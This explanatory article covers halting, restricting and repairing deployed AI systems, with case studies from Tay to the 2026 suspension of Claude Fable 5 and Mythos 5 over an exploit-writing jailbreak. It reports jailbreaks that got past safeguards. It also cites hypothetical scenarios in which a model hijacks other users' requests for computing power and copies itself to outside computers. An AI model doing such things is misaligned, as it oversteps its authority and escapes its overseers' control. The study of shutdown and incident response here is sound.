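# Halting Deployed AI Systems over Unresolved Safety Problems, and Why That Differs from Fixing Them

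## Halting a deployed AI system and repairing it

An AI system is deployed once people or organisations outside its development team are using it. Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks for a user. Some users type into a chat window. Others reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and receive answers. Engineers use "training" for the computation that produces a model and "inference" for running the finished model.

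Deployed AI systems sometimes turn out to have safety faults. A model may explain how to make a poison gas, encourage a user's suicidal thoughts, or take an action nobody authorised. The developer or a government can then halt the system, which means stopping people from using it until someone has dealt with the fault. A halt prevents exposure to the fault while it lasts, but it does not repair the fault. If nobody changes anything during the halt, a model that would explain how to make the gas before it will still do so when it returns to use.

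### Four responses to a fault

A developer can halt all or part of a system by cutting off every user, everyone outside a list of approved customers, or a single function such as web browsing. In each case, the affected use stops but can be restored later. In two early cases, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, within three days because it made things up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites both in a framework for dealing with dangers discovered after release.

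A rollback replaces the system with an earlier version, so that service continues. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The Decoder reported that the company then decided to block future updates over faults of this kind. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If nobody can tell whether it does, O'Brien and colleagues would allow the developer to withdraw older versions as well.

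A mitigation reduces the harm without removing its cause. A typical example is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The main model can still produce the harmful answer, and a user may be able to get it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards.

A repair removes the cause. O'Brien and colleagues make much the same distinction between containment and remediation. Suppose a user is designing a pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the account contains the incident, unless the design is already circulating. Either way, remediation matters because it stops the model from helping the next such user. It is slower than containment because it may require changes to the model and extensive testing, partly to check that the changes have not caused new faults.

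The line between mitigation and repair is blurred in practice. One remedy O'Brien and colleagues list is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give answers they prefer. They acknowledge in a note that this does not directly remove a dangerous capability and only steers the model away from using it, though they would count it as removal if users can effectively no longer access the capability. Under the stricter definition, it is a mitigation.

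In one invented scenario, a company withdraws its model because attackers are using a leaked rival model to find prompts that beat its filters. The company trains its detection systems against the leaked model, tests the result and restores service. The restored system has better defences, but nothing in the scenario removes the model's ability to produce dangerous instructions. A customer who heard that the company had "fixed" the problem would misunderstand what had changed.

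### Stopping use and stopping development

A deployment moratorium binds several developers or users at once, for a set time or until some condition is met, whereas a company that halts only its own product leaves its rivals running theirs. A moratorium is easy to confuse with a development pause, which stops the training of new models but leaves existing ones running. The best-known call to stop AI was for a development pause.

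That call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a "moratorium". That word may be one source of the confusion, since they meant a moratorium on training. They wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems safer and more accurate, and did not want those systems withdrawn. Nine days later, the institute's staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that the pause implied no ban on "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market".

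In the debate that followed, even supporters of an international moratorium agreed that current systems would stay in service and that any ban would apply to more dangerous ones. Later proposals take the same approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval for runs above 10²². People could continue to use existing AI. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would prohibit training another model on that scale but allow DeepSeek-R1 to keep running. Inspectors would have to check whether computer chips were doing inference or training,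 because only the training would be illegal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also uses a cap on training computation, which rises once a set condition is met.

A development pause does little about harm from models that people already have. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most capable AI, but wrote that they would expect major changes even if capabilities stayed frozen at the current level. One Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a single project, faster than people could patch them. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month was a halt, not the kind of pause Favaro and Clark discussed, because it concerned models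 already in use.

California enacted a narrow deployment moratorium in September 2026. Until 1 January 2031, the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make or sell a toy for children under 16 that contains a companion chatbot. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives humanlike replies and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to a California State Senate press release, the purpose is to give lawmakers time to modernise the rules before a new class of products reaches children. The law stops short of a full halt because it bans only manufacture and sale, so a child who already owns such a toy may keep talking to it.

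### Uses, failures and severity

A short formula shows what each response changes:

expected harm per day = N × p × s

Here N is the number of uses per day, p is the chance that a single use produces a harmful failure, and s is the average severity of a failure, in whatever unit suits the case. A halt temporarily sets N to zero, or lowers it if the halt is partial. A repair lowers p, and a complete repair removes all of the fault's contribution to p. A rollback replaces the current p with that of the older version. Mitigations lower p or s, but only as long as nobody bypasses them.

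A hypothetical system with ten million uses a day and a p of one in a million produces 10 harmful failures a day. If its developer switches it off for 19 days, the halt prevents 190 failures, ignoring any that happen on other systems its users move to. If the system returns on the 20th day with the same p, it again produces 10 failures a day.

Suppose instead that the developer keeps the system running and adds a filter that catches 99% of one type of fault, which accounts for 30% of the failures. The filter stops 10 × 0.30 × 0.99 = 2.97 failures a day, and about 7 still get through. The table compares these options and some combinations, all with the same invented figures.

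| Response | Failures in the first 19 days | Failures per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 10 |
| Halt, then return unchanged | 0 | 10 |
| Filter from the first day, no halt | about 134 | about 7 |
| Halt, with the filter in place at return | 0 | about 7 |
| No halt, complete repair on day 20 | 190 | 0 |
| Halt, complete repair before return | 0 | 0 |

People who ask for a halt presumably hope for the outcome in the last row. That outcome requires someone to have a complete repair ready by day 20, and the halt only provides time to work on it.

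Counting failures can mislead when some are much worse than others. If each failure of the filtered type does ten times the harm of any other, the system causes 3 × 10 + 7 = 37 units of harm a day without the filter and about 7.3 with it. The filter reduces the number of failures by 30% and the harm by 80%. A developer who knows which faults are severe can therefore prevent much of the harm with a narrow mitigation. But p may also rise. Jailbreaks spread among users, and attackers improve on them, so a system redeployed unchanged may fail more than 10 times a day.

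Ten million uses is modest compared with ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, which United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a p of one in a million would mean more than 2,500 failures a day. Small shares of users also add up to many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These people are at risk, and how many of them the model harms depends on how it answers them.

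OpenAI addressed this problem while keeping the service running. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its own standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in live traffic, leaving about a third of them. In the formula's terms, N stayed the same and p, for this one fault, fell to roughly a third. This reading is rough because an answer can miss OpenAI's standard without hurting anyone, but it does show that a developer can lower p without a halt.

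Developers seldom know precisely the probability p that a query will cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any failure, and the developer would need about three million queries for a 95% chance. A system can therefore pass its test without a failure and still fail about 10 times a day when it handles 10 million queries a day.

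Jones and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem. The p in the formula is an average, but a few unusually dangerous queries often account for much of the risk. For each test query, they estimated how likely the model was to give the unwanted answer, even where it usually refused. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. This is a real advance on a test that only finds no failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. For the invented system's 10 failures a day, the range would be 1 to 100.

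### The case for halting

The argument for a halt is strongest when nobody understands the fault. To repair a system, someone has to find the cause, change the system without breaking something else, and show that the change worked. Even a filter needs a description of what to look for. A halt needs neither a diagnosis nor an estimate of p. Because N multiplies every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has noticed, setting it to zero stops them all as soon as the system stops taking requests.

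In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a night shift faces such a decision. A model begins to return answers unrelated to what users asked. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers, but the strange answers continue. By five in the morning, the security team suspects a hack but cannot identify its source. The chief executive is asleep, and the team leader switches the model off anyway. The engineers establish only later that the model itself had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. It would have continued if the team had waited for the diagnosis. Operators of nuclear reactors and stock exchanges also use emergency shutdowns to keep a failure already under way from becoming a catastrophe.

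Halting a system needlessly can also be easier to undo than wrongly leaving it running. A developer can switch a halted system back on, although this does not restore what users lost in the meantime. If the system is left running and produces a pathogen design, the developer may be unable to take the design back once it has spread. When the worst outcome is both severe and irreversible, a halt can be right even if the fault later proves minor.

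The demand to turn an AI system off until someone has fixed it is simple to state but hard to carry out. Tay and Galactica suggest that companies can turn a system off within days or hours. But O'Brien and colleagues note that both were so new that little else depended on them, and they worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on. They also limit their framework to models that a developer or another supplier controls through an interface. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, and the developer has no way to stop the copies. The demand also depends on somebody being able to fix the fault and to tell when they have fixed it.

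## How a system in use is switched off

Most commercial models run on servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer's software receives each customer's request and passes it to a copy of the model. To switch the model off, the developer changes that software so that it returns an error message or sends the request to a different model. The trained parameters stay in storage unchanged, so the developer can restore service just as easily.

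### Five kinds of restriction

A developer can usually restrict a system without shutting it down completely. O'Brien and colleagues sort the available restrictions into five kinds, which a developer can combine: limits on who can use the system, how often they can use it, which features it offers and what it can be used for, as well as full shutdown.

A developer can limit who can use a model with a blocklist, which shuts out particular accounts, addresses or groups, or with an allowlist, which admits only approved ones. OpenAI used a blocklist in 2023 to shut out users in Italy during a dispute with the Italian data protection authority. An allowlist suits an emergency better because it works even when the developer can't identify the attackers. However, the developer must know who its important customers are, and people who reach a model through another company's app are hard to identify.

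Frequency limits cap how many prompts a user can send in an hour, or how many people or applications can use the model at all. In June 2025 Google stopped expanding Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini model to search a person's photo library, while the feature had very few users. A Google manager, quoted in PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy*, said the company was working on the feature's speed and quality. A company could use the same cap for a safety fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and users find that they can now run autonomous agents on the model, including some that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and lifts it again months later. A cap would do little about a fault where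 one bad answer is enough to cause harm, such as a pathogen design.

Feature limits remove part of what the system does. A developer can shorten the text a model can process at once, end conversations after a set number of exchanges, or filter out certain answers. Google's removal of a label from its photo app, described below, is one example. O'Brien and colleagues also count retraining to remove a dangerous capability as a feature limit.

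Use-case limits forbid certain applications of a model that is otherwise available. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. The model can still perform a task that a contract forbids, so the developer has to find out how customers are using it. The developer can also cut off the model's access to tools such as a web browser, which requires less trust in customers.

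A full shutdown withdraws the model from all users. OpenAI did this with its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was not accurate enough. O'Brien and colleagues list some stronger versions: cutting power to the part of the data centre that runs the model, destroying the model and its data, or barring the model's return until independent reviewers approve. Destroying a model is not a halt in the sense used here, since the developer cannot bring it back.

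### Preparing for a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage procedure from computer security: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Much of the work comes before anything has gone wrong, when the developer identifies how its model could contribute to a catastrophe, decides what evidence will trigger which restriction, and records who can order it. For example, evidence that somebody is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen might trigger an emergency meeting, after which managers would restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation of the model.

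They also discuss how widely to share the authority to stop a system. On Toyota's production line, any worker can halt production by pulling a cord. Some triggers may have to be automatic, because a company might need about an hour to get its executives on a call. In 2012, Knight Capital, a financial firm, lost $440 million in under an hour because of a fault in its trading software.

During the monitoring stage, staff retest the deployed model and watch its inputs and outputs, along with user complaints and news reports. They sort the resulting alerts into real incidents, harmless activity such as an authorised security test, and false alarms. The alert threshold is hard to set, because staff may miss a catastrophe if it is too high, but if it is too low, they learn to ignore alerts or an automatic system withdraws the model unnecessarily. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for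 mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

Execution starts once staff confirm a serious incident. The developer tells the government and any other companies whose models may share the problem, applies the restriction, and moves customers who depend on the model to a fallback. In the follow-up stage, it tries to repair the fault, tests the result, compensates customers where its contracts require it, and investigates why nobody caught the problem earlier. A developer whose contracts promise a minimum level of service has a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back early, so O'Brien and colleagues advise adding an exception for emergencies to those contracts.

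The fallback matters most to customers for whom an interruption is itself dangerous. An emergency service might keep its access through an allowlist, go back to an older model, use conventional software, or return the work to human staff. Each option has a weakness. An allowlist leaves the faulty model running for the customers whose work is most sensitive, and attackers may break into their accounts. In the scenario of the leaked rival model, the company rejects an allowlist for that reason. An older model may be unable to process documents as long as the newer one accepted. Human staff can take over only if the customer still employs enough people who know the work.

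O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require fallbacks, though they concede that some customers will build poor ones or none. For the most serious uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they suggest that keeping AI out may be safer than relying on a backup. Their procedure dates from 2023 and they illustrate it mainly with hypothetical incidents, so it is more useful for identifying what a developer should consider than for judging how well a shutdown would go.

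### Removing a feature instead of repairing it

A partial halt can last for years if the developer finds it easier to do without the feature than to repair it. Google launched its Photos app in May 2015 with software that labelled the people, places and objects in a user's pictures. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, and promised to fix the problem.

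The label had not returned by 2018, when WIRED published *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*. The latest published test appears to be from May 2023. For The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), reporters collected 44 images and searched them with several companies' apps. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. The only primates it recognised were lemurs. Apple's app did much the same, and its one result for "gorilla" was a picture showing the words "Gorilla Tape".

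Google had therefore removed more than the original label. A spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and joined the company after the incident, agreed with removing the gorilla label "at least for a while", because few people need the label and a mistake is very offensive. The removal seems to have prevented that one insult, and it inconvenienced Google little and users not much more.

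Blocking the word in Google Photos did not address the cause. Two former employees said that Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few staff to try the feature before launch. Years later, according to a person who worked there, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests, and the company rushed out a correction before the product reached customers. The Nest error shows that blocking a word in one app had not prevented a similar error in another, though it does not show that the Photos software still had the original fault.

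The same mistake can also appear under a different label, which a block on "gorilla" would not stop. In Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, a Berlin lawyer reports that an iPhone filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". This is weak evidence of racial bias by itself, because a white colleague of Kayser-Bril had seen the same happen with pictures of her children.

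It is unclear whether Google could now restore the label safely. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated in 2023 that Google and Apple might already be able to tell primates from people and were holding back to protect their reputations. Google's image search tool, Lens, gave this some support: it would not name a gorilla in a photo, but it returned other pictures of gorillas as visual matches. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fault remains or Google has repaired it but does not trust the repair, because the feature that would show which is off.

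Google Photos still seems to block some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user who got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana" but found the same pictures by searching for "hemp". The outlet did not test the gorilla label.

### Copies the developer cannot reach

Google could remove its label from every user's app because it controlled the service. If the company behind DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, discovered a serious fault in it, the company would have less control. It could stop offering the model on its own servers, ask download sites to delete the file, and publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install the correction. Careful users might install it, but people who wanted the dangerous behaviour would have reason to keep the old copy.

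A closed model can end up in the same position if someone steals or leaks its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues also consider a hypothetical model that copies itself to outside computers without permission. In either case, the developer can shut down its own service, but the copies elsewhere keep running.

Cloud companies offer a partial remedy. The largest models need more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most large-scale use takes place in data centres owned by a few companies. These companies bill customers by the amount of computing they rent, so they already know who uses a great deal of it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that cloud companies help trace harmful deployments and shut them down at the request of the police. Some vendors offer off-switches for AI systems on their own platforms. Before a shutdown, somebody would have to trace the incident to a particular customer.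 This check would not cover a smaller open-weight model on a private machine.

The developer's business partners may also hold copies of the model. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. If a partner runs its own copy, its customers can keep using the model after the developer switches off its servers, until the partner acts too. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer keep a record of everyone who holds the parameters or hosts the model, and require them by contract to carry out its restrictions. Such a contract gives the developer a legal claim against a slow partner, but in an emergency the developer would still have to wait for the partner to comply.

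### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Removal can be slow even when nobody is hiding a copy, because customers build models into their work. In 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered its units and contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. The dispute was over contract terms rather than a technical fault. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes".

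On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave them six months to phase out existing deployments. They needed the time because Claude was already widely embedded in military and national security platforms (Fortune, 2026), including Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that the military used to analyse intelligence.

The deadline then moved twice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo allowing 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A second memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Orders also took time to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force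 issued its own on 21 May, and on 9 July its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

Even the inventory was difficult, because software companies buy components from one another and a contractor may not know that a program it uses sends requests to Claude. The March memo also allowed exemptions for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk. A lawyer quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) took the exemptions as an acknowledgement that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain.

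Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). BBC News Mundo reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). That report came 220 days after the first order, which had allowed 181 days.

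The people responsible for the change described it as painless. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had an interest in saying so, and checking their claims would require figures on the quality and speed of the military's work. Michael did admit one mistake: the Pentagon had relied on a single model. It had no tested fallback when it decided to remove Claude.

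The technical switch was probably the quick part. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer.

The case is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of removal than about safety. The Pentagon could allow seven months because it objected to the contract, and Claude was no more dangerous to use in August than in January. If Claude had had a serious technical fault, the same timetable would have left users exposed to it for months. An immediate cut-off would have avoided that exposure but left some units without a tool they depended on.

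### How routine retirement differs

Developers routinely switch models off for commercial reasons, usually after they have released something better. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the timing on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Developers announced a version's retirement a median of 11 months into its life and stopped serving it after a median of 16. The difference between the medians suggests a notice period of roughly five months, though this is only an approximation, so the Pentagon's 180 days were close to an ordinary retirement schedule.

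Most customers have stopped using a model by the time its developer announces its retirement. The typical leading version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and had about one-fortieth of its peak share at the time of the announcement. But a safety halt can come at any point, including the first weeks, when customers have just finished moving to the model and use it most.

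Two details in the same data make routine retirement look more disruptive. First, the whole market grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so a version with a small share can still be heavily used. The median leading version still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less on the platform than it had at the start. Second, the decline in share varied by task. A version lost half its share of programming use in about nine weeks, but its share of translation use did not decline. Some customers evidently find a model that suits them and keep using it until the developer retires it.

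OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one piece of text in their software. Zhang and colleagues expect large organisations to switch more slowly if they have tested and approved a particular model for their own systems. The Pentagon's experience fits this expectation. Five months' notice may be barely enough for such a customer, and a safety halt may come with no notice.

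### What remains after shutdown

Once the last customer has stopped using the system, it produces no new failures, but its earlier outputs may continue to cause harm. Frimpong (2026) uses the term "AI debris" for anything a withdrawn system leaves behind that still affects decisions, trust or an organisation's abilities. *AI Debris* lists six kinds: lost public trust, unsettled responsibility, lost human skill, corrupted records, altered procedures, and continuing disadvantage for the people the system treated unfairly.

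Records corrupted by an AI system can continue to mislead people after the system is switched off. Suppose a system gives a benefits claimant a high fraud score, which goes into the claimant's file. A caseworker who opens the file a year after the shutdown may still treat the score as an established fact, and a replacement system trained on the agency's old files could learn the same bias. Altered procedures can persist too, as staff may keep sorting cases into categories the system introduced long after they have forgotten where the categories came from.

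Frimpong's best evidence comes from the Netherlands. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority flagged possible fraud in childcare benefit applications with an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services took children from their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

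The earlier formula for expected harm per day would leave out most of this, because it counts only new failures. Switching the algorithm off in 2019 brought its N to zero, but families that had already gone bankrupt remained so. More surprisingly, Frimpong also argues that an algorithm can go on influencing new decisions after its withdrawal. The Dutch case does not show this, so Frimpong uses the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool, but Frimpong suggests that three years of its scores may have shaped how recruiters judged applicants afterwards. This is plausible, but Frimpong acknowledges that it is an inference, since nobody outside Amazon has verified what happened to its hiring.

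Frimpong proposes a checklist for retiring a system. The organisation would preserve a record of the decisions the system influenced, investigate what went wrong, compensate or otherwise help the people harmed, give them a way to challenge past decisions, and name someone who remains responsible after the system is withdrawn. Frimpong doubts that many organisations would do this voluntarily, and looks to regulators and public purchasing rules to require it. The checklist suits a tax authority, which has a file on every family it investigated. The developer of a general chatbot would struggle with the first step, because it seldom knows which answers people acted on or where they are using the software its model wrote.

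## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off for everyone in under five hours, whereas the Pentagon had taken seven months to stop using Claude. The reason this time was a suspected technical fault. The two models began to return two weeks later, and the public version came back after about 19 days with a new safety classifier. Much of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, and officials gave their side mostly through anonymous briefings.

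### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The safety of the public product therefore depended on its safeguards.

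Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic chose its partners. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. Before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

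Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a jailbreak that got it to identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service, told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

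At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports.

Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the problem only as a "national security threat". At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad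 or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reported that the requirement would stand until the Commerce Department sent another letter.

The export rule allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had suspended both for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule's legal grounds as novel and uncertain.

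### The return in two stages

By Sunday, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently provide. By 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that would include a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

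Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained suspended. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

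The model with fewer safeguards returned first, probably because officials could check the names on an allowlist within days. A model open to the public needs safeguards that work no matter who signs up, and the government was still negotiating over those.

The public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four days before the shutdown. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

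### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the administration's case the day after the shutdown, in a post described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he declined. He said they would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem. He also argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a bypass to that weapon minor. Another official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, accused the company of "recklessness" in its response.

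*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument. It pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without strong safeguards too dangerous to release publicly. If users can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, it argued, the public version poses much the same danger, and governments do intervene when other technologies create risks of that size.

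In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had seen the jailbreak uncover only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. Anthropic argued that government recalls over narrow jailbreaks would stop practically every new release in the industry.

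By the end of June, Anthropic had also tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models. It reported that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

Independent experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. More than 100 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, SC Media reports. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that this judgement rested partly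 on their daily work with rival models, which makes it useful evidence of how the models compare but weaker evidence of whatever the NSA had found.

Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block weakens its description of the jailbreak as routine defensive work. The list includes exploit development, which Anthropic considers high-risk even though security professionals do it too, and the code that Amazon's researchers obtained seems to fall at least close to that category. Anthropic judges a jailbreak's severity largely by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, so if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, an attacker gained nothing. That is a good answer to the claim that the output was dangerous, but a weaker one to the claim that the safeguards had failed.

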